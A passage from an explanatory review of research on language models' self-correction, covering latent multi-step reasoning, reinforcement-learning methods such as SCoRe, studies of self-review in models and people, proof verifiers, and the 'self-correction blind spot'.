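Balesni and colleagues also found exceptions. Models could combine two invented facts without writing if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, and could often combine an invented fact with one they had learned in their original training. The exception for facts in the prompt doesn't hold for every model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", with three possible years, and asked for Bob's birth year. Immediately after training on a trillion tokens of text, models with up to 8 billion weights couldn't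 reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The best reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the question. Unlike Balesni's models, these had not yet been trained to answer questions.

Larger models do better at answering multi-step questions without visible reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. All the models scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro is no longer a leading model, so the limit is probably higher now.

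Gemini 3 Pro got those scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. Without the added numbers, it scored 46% and 18%. In Wei and colleagues' 2022 tests, a row of dots in place of the reasoning didn't help at all. Newer models can apparently use meaningless tokens for extra computation, so some of the benefit of a long chain of thought may come from its length alone. But even with the added numbers, no model got reliably past three steps, whereas a model that writes out intermediate results can in principle continue for as long as the problem requires.

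### How training produces backtracking

A model can carry results forward without noticing that one of them is wrong. Reasoning models seem to have learned some of their ability to notice errors from reinforcement learning. R1's reward didn't depend on what its reasoning contained, so an attempt that took a wrong turn and recovered received as much reward as one that never went wrong. On problems where the model often started badly, the successful attempts would therefore have included many recoveries, and training made such text more likely. R1's competition scores rose during training, but the model was also getting better at mathematics, so the rise doesn't show how much of the improvement came from backtracking.

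Researchers at Google DeepMind trained revision directly. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a question, told it that there might be an error, and asked for a second attempt without telling it whether the first was right. If the reward depends only on the second answer, the model can simply learn to give its best answer first and repeat it. Their method, SCoRe, starts by training the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. It then adds a bonus for improvement:

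reward for the second attempt = *r*₂ + α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. The reward is 1 if the model repeats a right answer, 1 + α if it changes a wrong answer to a right one, and −α if it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, but only 41.4% after revising its answers. After training, revising raised its score from 60.0% to 64.4%. The original model's revisions changed 4.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong. For the trained model, those figures were 5.8% and 1.4%, so most of the improvement in its revisions came from leaving right answers alone.

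### Whether the behaviour predicts right answers

Self-correction is now common in the text of reasoning models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models, mostly from the same families. GPT-4o marked which behaviours appeared in each of 15,282 responses from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion weights. Self-correction, meaning any revision of an earlier step or claim, appeared in about 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3–15% of the other models' responses.

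Text-only models were right 12.4 percentage points more often when a response contained self-correction than when it didn't. This gap understates the connection, because models correct themselves more on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often. To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer 250 maths problems eight times each. On the same problem, responses with self-correction were right more often than those without it, by about 27 points in the model's reasoning version and 8 points in its ordinary version. Among responses in which GPT-4o had found a failure, such as an invalid inference, the difference was 39 points.

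We would expect this if self-correction fixes some answers that have gone wrong and does little for the rest, but it is still a correlation. A model may write "wait, that's wrong" and then succeed because it had already found a better approach. The link also weakens in larger models. In a family of models that can read images, it fell from 30 points at 2 billion weights to 6 at 32 billion, although the largest reasoning model corrected itself in 61% of its responses. The "self-correction" label also covers revisions made before the model has reached any answer, and further reflection rarely changes an answer once the model has reached one.

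Other behaviours that make a response look thoughtful had no clear value. Text-only models were 14 points less accurate when they expressed doubt, and considering alternatives made almost no difference. Reasoning models also did worse than ordinary ones on a test of logical arguments (54.1% against 58.4%) and recovered from their failures less than half as often.

### Learning from one's own errors

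If backtracking is a habit, models should be able to learn it from examples, which takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 sudoku. They took correct solutions and inserted mistakes into a fifth of them. One solution gives 9872 + 86380 as 106252, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct sum, 96252. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the mistake.

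The models learned to spot inserted mistakes very well. Wu and colleagues then showed them mistakes that a copy of the same model, trained only on correct solutions, had made on its own. On sudoku, the rate at which Qwen2.5 recognised an error fell from 94% to 8%. On multiplication, it still recognised 78% of these errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the same wrong step. Accuracy rose by less than five points for every model on multiplication, and by about ten points for two of the three models on sudoku.

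The inserted mistakes resembled the models' own but occurred in different places. For each model, at least 95% of a sample of its own multiplication errors matched one of 10,000 inserted errors digit for digit. An inserted error lands at a random point, where the model would probably have got the step right and can detect the mistake. Its own error comes at a step it was prone to get wrong, so it may well miss the mistake on the next line too. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model trains on the mistakes it actually makes.

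Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, also used supervised training, but on a model's own attempts. The model solved maths problems and criticised its solutions. The researchers kept the criticisms that led to the right answer and trained the model to write more like them. This raised the average score of a 7-billion-weight version of R1 on four benchmarks from 58.5% to 61.7%, whereas training on its own correct solutions raised the score only to 59.1%. A further round of reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4o also scored how truthful and specific the reflections were, raised the average to 65.1%. The smallest model gained only half a point from the supervised stage.

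Wang and colleagues also had the 7-billion-weight model review another model's answers to the 30 AIME 2024 problems, seven of which were correct.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| After training on its own criticisms | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 9 | 1 | 15 |

Training raised the share of problems the reviewers solved when reviewing someone else's answer from 20% to 50%, a large improvement, though on only 30 problems. The same reviewers did better when they worked from scratch, solving 56% before training and 63% after all the training. Reading a mostly wrong solution seems to have held them back, and training reduced that effect without removing it. For some of the "fixed" answers, the reviewer may also have ignored the solution and solved the problem again.

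Like R1's training, this method relied on known right answers.

### Systems that check their own proofs

A proof can reach the correct conclusion through an invalid step, so checking the final answer isn't enough, and a formal proof checker can't read ordinary mathematical prose. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to check written proofs. This verifier receives the problem, the proof and a marking scheme, but no reference solution. It describes any faults and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Experts first marked a set of proofs, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the verifier for scores close to theirs.

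A verifier trained this way can give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it reports. The researchers therefore trained another model to judge whether the faults were real, and added its assessment to the reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate.

They then trained a model to write proofs, with a reward based mainly on the verifier's score. The model also had to grade its own proof, and part of the reward depended on how accurate that grade was. If the proof had a gap, the model received a higher reward for reporting it than for calling the proof complete, and a still higher one for fixing the gap before it finished.

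In use, one model writes, marks and revises each proof. On difficult problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad, its proofs scored higher as the researchers allowed more rounds of revision, up to eight. However, those scores came from the verifier, which the model had been trained to satisfy. Human experts marked its competition proofs, and it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. But it wrote many proofs of each competition problem, marked each proof many times and refined the best, so these results don't measure how much a single self-review would improve a first attempt.

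## The view that written self-review mostly repeats or defends the first answer

In 2023 several papers reported that language models got more answers right when they criticised and revised their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that could correct its answer wouldn't give the right one the first time. When they repeated some of the experiments with the models judging their own answers, accuracy fell. Researchers have since disagreed about whether this happens because the models defend their first answers, start again from scratch, or lack the room to check.

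### Where the claim comes from

Huang and colleagues had a model answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, a program with the correct answers stopped the process as soon as the model was right. GPT-3.5's accuracy then rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on grade-school maths, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. But stopping there also kept the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. In the other version, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

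| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2, maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, the change more often introduced an error than corrected one. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that 30 days of yogurt cost $75. When told to find problems with this answer, it reported a mistake it hadn't made. In another problem, it had applied a 25% reduction for absent party guests twice, and the same instruction led it to find and fix the error.

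Part of the drop in scores came from the wording of the review prompt, because an instruction to find problems implies that there are some. GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 points on maths after one review with a prompt to report any serious problems, but only half a point with a prompt to verify whether the answer was correct. Still, none of the wordings Huang and colleagues tried raised a model above its first score.

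Huang and colleagues found two other reasons why earlier papers had reported gains. First, one of the Self-Refine tasks was to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly say to use all of them, while the feedback listed the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model's first answer covered 81.8% of the words, compared with 67.0% after revision in the original experiment. Adding Self-Refine's revision step to the better prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%. Second, some methods used more responses per problem. Copies of GPT-3.5 that read and criticised one another's answers got 83.0% of the maths problems right using nine responses per problem, but a majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2%.

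All these models are now several generations old, but researchers still cite the result. *AhaPro*, a benchmark of picture puzzles, cited it in November 2026. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* had already made an exception in 2024 for models that get large-scale training in self-correction.

### People and models under the same procedure

Huang and colleagues had no human comparison, so their results don't show whether people would have done better. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same two-step task. Each answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer and decided whether to keep or change that answer. The people were crowdworkers in India, usually four or five for each question.

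There were three tasks. The first was to read 908 film reviews and guess each one's rating from 1 to 10. The second used 709 maths questions, each with an answer already selected that could be wrong, and the task was to pick which of four explanations led to that answer. The third was to answer 250 questions about the order of events in a text. For the ratings, the researchers measured mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rating, so a guess two points off counts as 4.

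| First pass → second pass | Film ratings (error) | Maths (% right) | Order of events (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
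| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |

People's error on the film ratings fell by 17.8%, while every model's error rose by between 5.1% and 29.2%. On the maths task, people's accuracy rose by five percentage points, a relative increase of 6.0%, and the models' accuracy barely changed.

The film ratings are the more striking result, but they make a weaker comparison because people started with a larger error than any model and so had more room to improve. Even after revising, people did worse than four of the five models had done at first. The maths result is stronger evidence because people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet started level, and people then gained five points while Claude lost more than one.

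A model can also change its answer just because it is answering again. To allow for this, Tao and colleagues ran the second pass with and without the earlier answer in view, ten times each. On the film ratings, all five models did worse when shown the earlier answer. On maths, showing it made no statistically significant difference for four models, and Claude did about two points worse. In Tao and colleagues' table, Claude gains a significant 1.8 points on the order of events, although they write that no model gained significantly on any task.

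Two newer models did much the same on the maths task. GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%, averaged over five runs. GPT-5-mini had little room to improve, and its drop is about the size of the variation between runs, but GPT-5.2's drop is larger than that variation. The smaller model unexpectedly scored over 12 points higher, perhaps because it reasoned for longer before replying.

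Tao and colleagues also had people and models revise each other's answers. People improved answers from nearly every source, or at least did no net harm. Models made one another's film ratings worse but improved people's ratings, which were less accurate to begin with. On maths, only DeepSeek-R1, by far the strongest model, improved answers from most sources. The researchers conclude that a model mostly replaces the answer it is given with something close to what it would have said anyway, which helps when the original was weaker. This is better evidence that models start again than that they defend a first answer.

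### What happens when a model knows its answer is wrong

A review can fail because the model doesn't notice an error or because it can't fix one. To test these separately on the maths task, Tao and colleagues told the model whether each of its answers was right or wrong, without revealing the correct one, and let it answer again. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix a third of its wrong answers.

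| Model | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 17.1% |
| Random guess among the other three | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |

Llama and Mistral did worse than guessing, so they must often have repeated the answer they had just been told was wrong, or chosen another tempting wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1's lead is less impressive than it looks because it got only about 37 questions wrong. It fixed about 15 of them, and guessing would have fixed 12. All five models scored higher than they had without the hint, by up to 7.4 points, but for the weaker models much of that gain came from not changing right answers. The models kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right.

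Even without the hint, models changed wrong maths answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. On the film ratings the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6, so they could barely distinguish wrong ratings from right ones.

That sense still barely improved the models' maths scores. GPT-4o started with four right answers for every wrong one, so its score would rise only if it corrected wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. When it changed a wrong answer, the new answer could also be wrong.

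### How much the comparison with people can show

The models in this study wrote very little while reviewing their answers. The prompt asked for an answer followed by a comment of one or two sentences, so a non-reasoning model had to commit to its revised answer before writing any explanation. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that reasoning written after the answer didn't help. People wrote equally short comments, but they could reread the review and think it over before they typed. Tao and colleagues don't report how long people took, so we don't know how much of people's improvement came from extra thinking time.

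Of the five main models, only DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it replies. It still made its film ratings worse, so a lack of room to reason can't be the whole explanation.

The prompt also described the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree, which may have encouraged changes. When Tao and colleagues repeated the film ratings with a neutral prompt that asked the models to change an answer only if they found a specific error, the models revised far less often and the harm shrank but didn't disappear.

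The human results may have a problem too. Tao and colleagues' figures for how much people agreed with one another combine people who revised their own answers with people who revised someone else's. If the accuracy figures do the same, some of the human gain came from seeing another person's opinion, which is outside information.

The study is good evidence that a quick second look helped the people in it but not the models. It is much weaker evidence about a model that writes out a careful check before deciding.

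### Whether self-review needs outside information

Tao and colleagues explain their results with information theory. A model produces its first answer from the question, its training and some random sampling. Rereading that answer gives the model no information about the right answer that it couldn't already have got from the question. On this argument, a review can't reduce the model's uncertainty unless new information comes from outside, such as a test result.

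They measure the effect of a review in bits. If *p* is the share of a model's repeated attempts that give the right answer, then

gain = log₂(*p* after review / *p* before review)

A rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% is a gain of about 0.26 bits. As Tao and colleagues acknowledge, the gain in bits is only the change in accuracy on a different scale. Their reported gain of about zero bits on maths therefore restates the accuracy result and isn't separate evidence for the theory.

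The argument would also rule out improvements that do happen. The question of whether 391 is prime already determines the answer, because 391 = 17 × 23, so in the information-theoretic sense there is no uncertainty to reduce. But a person can wrongly answer yes, try dividing by 17, and find the mistake without any outside information. They needed more computation, and the review provided it. A chain of thought also comes entirely from the question and the model, so the same argument would imply that written steps can't help, and they clearly do. It would also imply that people can't improve their answers just by rereading them.

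The argument is stronger when the question doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. Two people can write nearly identical reviews of a film and rate it 7 and 8, and no amount of thinking about the text will reveal who gave which rating. Similarly, a model that never learned a date can't find it by checking its work. But this only explains why self-review might fail to help. An ideal reasoner would ignore a useless first answer and do no worse, so something else must cause the rise in the models' errors. Tao and colleagues suggest that the models move towards their default ratings on a second pass, but say that their data don't rule out other causes.

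If computation is the limit, self-review should work best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested such a case. In a satisfiability problem, the solver has to make every clause of a logical formula true, for example

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

Setting A and C to true and B to false works here. With many variables, finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses. The researchers gave five models 234 solvable problems and had the models review their own answers without outside help.

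| Problems solved | First answer | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% |

Review removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Simply answering again can't explain this, because a fresh attempt is on average no better than the first. But Huang and colleagues' point about prompts applies here. Only the review prompt included an instruction to check the clauses one by one, so some of the gain may come from better instructions.

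Stav and colleagues also tested models on 23 kinds of puzzle and had two other models rate how easy each kind was to check. Review helped more on kinds that were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). Models gained 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and lost 4.3 on film recommendations. In the word game Codenames, where no clue is simply right or wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns and its score fell.

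This fits Tao and colleagues' film ratings well, since a model has no way to check a rating, but it conflicts with the claim that self-review can never help without outside information.

### What reasoning models do after their first answer

A reasoning model can go back over its answer within a single chain of thought, without a separate review step. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, which had 7 to 685 billion weights, on five sets of maths problems. Another model marked every line that contained an answer to the problem. People who checked a sample of these marks agreed with 94% of them.

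Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. If a model gets 12, checks it by another method, gets 12 again and then stops, the check is one reflection, and it confirmed the answer. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a second look would seem more useful.

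The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because most first answers were right and had nothing to fix, and one response can contain many reflections. The share of wrong first answers that get fixed is a more informative measure. Kang and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-8B with a small detector that stopped it at its first candidate answer. It got 80.9% of the problems right, compared with 84.7% when it could continue. Continuing therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, while stopping early used 29.9% fewer tokens. Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

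If reflections change so little, it's unclear why models trained on long, reflective solutions do better. Kang and colleagues tested this by training two ordinary models on solutions with different amounts of reflection. They started with correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of each, cut after the first appearance of an answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the model that wrote the solution add a clean ending. They then trimmed the six resulting training sets to 28 million tokens each.

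Models trained on the most reflective set scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least reflective one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and the extra reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response. The researchers suggest that the longer training solutions show several ways to solve the same problem. They also varied how many of the training solutions contained a successful correction, from none to all, and the models became no better at correcting themselves. Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it added 7.7 points to first-answer accuracy and 0.1 to the gain from reflection.

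But Kang and colleagues only count text as reflection if it comes after the first candidate answer. If a model tries one approach, drops it because it leads to a contradiction, catches an arithmetic slip in the next approach and then reaches a correct answer, they would count that as getting it right on the first try. The 7.7 points could therefore include a lot of improved backtracking. Their results show that checking a finished answer adds little for these models on maths problems, but leave open how often models catch mistakes before they reach an answer.

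d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at changes of direction anywhere in the reasoning. They trained small models with reinforcement learning on maths, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and GPT-4o marked each place where a model dropped one strategy for another. This happened in only about 6.3% of more than a million responses, didn't become more common with training, and usually went with lower accuracy. Nyandwi and colleagues had found the opposite when they compared responses to the same problem, but they counted any revision of an earlier step, however small. The main model in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's study was also very weak, with 1.5 billion weights and 35% accuracy on maths after training.

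They did find that reconsidering helped when the model was most uncertain, as measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. In those cases, they added a line telling it to reconsider and had it answer again, which raised accuracy on a standard set of maths problems by 8.41 points. The model received no outside information about the answer. This probably worked because uncertain answers are more often wrong, so a review has more wrong answers to fix and fewer right ones to spoil.

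### Errors that spread into later solutions

Reasoning models sometimes solve a problem a second or third time before they reply. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoE* that these later solutions tend to be worse because errors from the first one spread into them. They compared the first solution with the later ones for five models on a maths competition and a set of graduate-level science questions, leaving out cases where both were right. In 13.0–21.2% of the remaining cases, the first solution was right and the later ones were wrong. In 0.9–7.1%, the first was wrong and the later ones were right. By these figures, later solutions corrected between 1% and 8% of wrong first solutions.

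To see how errors spread, the researchers had one model mark the errors in each solution and another link each error to the nearest earlier one that had caused it. If a model writes that a total is 13 when it should be 12 and later divides 13 by 2, the second error is a child of the first. The links form trees, and all the trees in a solution make up the "forest of errors" in the paper's title. Later solutions had more and larger trees. When a model fixed an error but left its cause in place, the cause soon produced a new error in 84% of cases. Fixing the error at the root of a tree reduced the number of errors in that tree by 58%.

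The researchers also inserted a hint that something earlier was wrong. Qwen3-8B made a real correction 67.1% of the time when it was still on its first solution. In later solutions, it made what the researchers call a fake correction 64.2% of the time, in which it edited the wording but kept the faulty reasoning, and it refused to change anything 31.1% of the time, which leaves about 5% real corrections. This is the best direct evidence that a model defends what it has written, and it suggests that the timing of a correction matters a great deal.

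The error counts are hard to take at face value. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B's first solutions averaged 3.9 trees with 5.6 errors each, or roughly 22 errors per solution. Yet the model got 95.9% of the problems right. Either most of the marked errors didn't matter, or the model recovered from them before it answered. Recovery would support the opposite view.

Jiang and colleagues' own tests also cast doubt on the claim that later solutions do harm. One version of their method did nothing except stop the model early, once several quick samples of its final answer agreed. Across seven models and five sets of questions, this changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points in either direction, while shortening responses by 30% to 64%. If later solutions often led models away from right answers, stopping early should have raised accuracy. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points when Kang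 and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B early, but they stopped it at the first answer it wrote, whether or not it had settled on that answer.

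## The view that correction needs a check from outside the model's own text

Writing out reasoning makes it possible to find mistakes, but the writer still has to check for them. According to the third view, writers seldom check their own text carefully enough, so reliable correction needs something from outside the text, such as a failed test, a proof checker or a person who disagrees. Experiments on people provide some of the best evidence that writers overlook mistakes they are able to find.

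### People who reject their own arguments

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems, each with an unstated premise and five possible answers. Participants chose an answer to each problem and wrote down why. They then saw the problems again, with their own answer and another participant's answer and argument, and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the researchers presented each participant's real answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's own.

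Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed the swap, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The rest rejected 56% of their own arguments. They rejected 66% of those for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right answers, so they weren't just being contrary. In a second experiment with 174 people, 46% said they had noticed. The others rejected 58% of their own arguments, including 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

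In the second experiment, people gave a quick answer, then had to justify it in writing and could change it as they did so. On the problem that the researchers later swapped, people changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The share of right answers fell from 63% to 57%. This fits Isler and Yilmaz's finding that written reasoning added nothing measurable when people revised an answer. Trouche and colleagues call the pattern selective laziness, meaning that people put little effort into testing an argument while they produce it, and more when it seems to come from someone else.

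The analysis left out the people who noticed the swap, about half of the participants, and those who had answered correctly were more likely to notice it. In the first experiment, 64% of them did, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. The remaining group therefore had a larger share of wrong answers to reject, and may also have included more people who had paid little attention to what they wrote.

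The swap also showed anyone who had answered wrongly the right answer, labelled as their own. Almost everyone then chose one of the two answers on the screen, so choosing at random would have made about half of them right. The share who were right rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second. People judged the arguments better than chance, but much of the improvement could have come from seeing the right answer.

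### The same mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) ran a similar test on language models. A chat model reads text in which markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies, and Tsui put the same mistake in one or the other. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model continues a reply that already gives the answer as 3. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model ended its reply without correcting the 3 in the first version, but told the user that 1 + 1 is 2 in the second.

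Tsui calls the difference between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own text / share corrected in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80% of errors that appear to be the user's and 30% of the same errors when they appear to be its own, its blind spot is 1 − 30/80, or 62.5%. A blind spot of zero means the model corrects both equally often. The average for 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%.

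| Right answers reached after a mistake (%) | Trivial questions | Grade-school maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the model's own text | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| The same, followed by the word "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Mistake in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

The models varied a lot. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the mistakes in its own text, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%. Tsui also used problems about shuffled objects, much like the one with the three cups. Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 99.6% of the time when a faulty solution was in the user's message, but 9.6% of the time when the same solution was in its own reply.

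Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the right answer, so the models must already have been able to fix most of these errors. This is evidence against the view that whatever causes an error also prevents a model from seeing it. It partly supports the third view, because the prompt to look again came from outside the model, but the models didn't need new facts or to be told whether their answers were right.

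However, every problem in Tsui's test contained a mistake, so the test couldn't measure how often "Wait" leads a model to spoil a right answer. Someone using a model doesn't know which answers are wrong, and Huang and colleagues found that instructions hinting at a problem can lead models to change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and "Wait" fixes half of its wrong answers. Its accuracy would still fall if "Wait" also spoiled more than about 6% of its right ones.

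### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into a chatbot. For ordinary chat models, these examples mostly show finished answers, with very few corrections. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "however" and "hmm". The typical example in the usual collections for these models contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170.

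To test this explanation, Tsui trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, over 98% of them from outside mathematics. On grade-school maths, the share of mistakes it corrected in its own text rose from 2% to 36%. Its blind spot across all three sets of problems fell by 76%. The blind spot is measured by comparing how often the model corrects its own mistakes and the user's, so a small part of that fall came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's mistakes, from 65% to 56% on grade-school maths. Models already trained to reason had little or no blind spot.

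Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two small models. At each layer, a model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers. Tsui recorded these numbers at the last token of each mistake and averaged them separately for mistakes in the model's reply and in the user's message. The difference between the averages gives a direction that separates the two kinds of text. Shifting Llama's numbers towards the user's side raised the share of grade-school maths mistakes it corrected from 1.9% to 25.8% when the shift was applied as it processed a mistake in its own reply. A random shift of the same size had no effect. The direction came from maths problems, but shifting along it also increased corrections on the trivial questions.

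This is good evidence that the model's internal record of who is speaking affects whether it corrects an error. It is only part of the explanation, because the same model corrected 65.2% of the mistakes in the user's message. "Wait" barely changed the model's activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way. Tsui acknowledges that the design also can't separate the effect of who made the mistake from the effect of where a new reply begins. A user's message calls for an answer, whereas a model continuing its own text can stop.

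### How much of this applies to real mistakes

The 64.5% figure comes from mistakes that the models hadn't made themselves. Tsui also collected answers in which three models with 7 or 8 billion weights had made an error and not corrected it, and showed these answers to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time across two collections of maths errors and one of factual errors.

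Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the errors planted in grade-school maths when they were in the user's message, but only 6.4% of its own errors from a collection of maths problems. Part of the gap arose because many of its own errors were on much harder problems, but it still corrected only 12.5% of them when the two hardest sets were excluded. Wu and colleagues saw a similar drop between inserted mistakes and real ones, which occur where the model is weak.

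Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, because a model may also fail to use what it knows when it reads a user's message. Some of the successes could instead be lucky second attempts. Either way, these small models usually fail to correct a real mistake even when it is presented as someone else's. Similarly, the models in Tao and colleagues' experiment barely improved on maths when the prompt described a model's own answer as another annotator's. Tsui suggests that multi-model systems could avoid the blind spot by passing one model's output to another as input, but these results suggest that the gain would be small if both are copies of the same model.

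People did much better with their own real mistakes, rejecting about two thirds of their wrong arguments. But unlike the models, they could see the right answer, so the real gap is probably smaller than the measured one.

### Different causes in people and in models

Trouche and colleagues explain selective laziness with the argumentative theory of reasoning, published by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber in 2011, which holds that reasoning works best in conversation. Someone who opens with a weak argument loses little, because they can use the listener's objections to improve it. But a listener who accepts a weak argument may be misled. So it makes sense for people to be easy on their own arguments and strict with other people's, especially when they disagree with the conclusion.

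That can't be why a language model does it. If Tsui is right, the models copied the habit from finished text. Writers usually remove their mistakes before anyone else sees them, so a model can learn what sound reasoning looks like without seeing how the writer corrected it. The models also did it without having given a different answer from the one they were judging, whereas participants in the human experiments believed they had given one.

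The remedy may depend on the cause. If the argumentative theory is right, people need someone to argue with, and writing more on their own may not help much. In one small model, a few thousand training examples removed most of the blind spot, and reasoning models hardly have it. For current reasoning models, then, the main reason for an external check is that there are errors they can't recognise even in someone else's text.

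### When feedback helps

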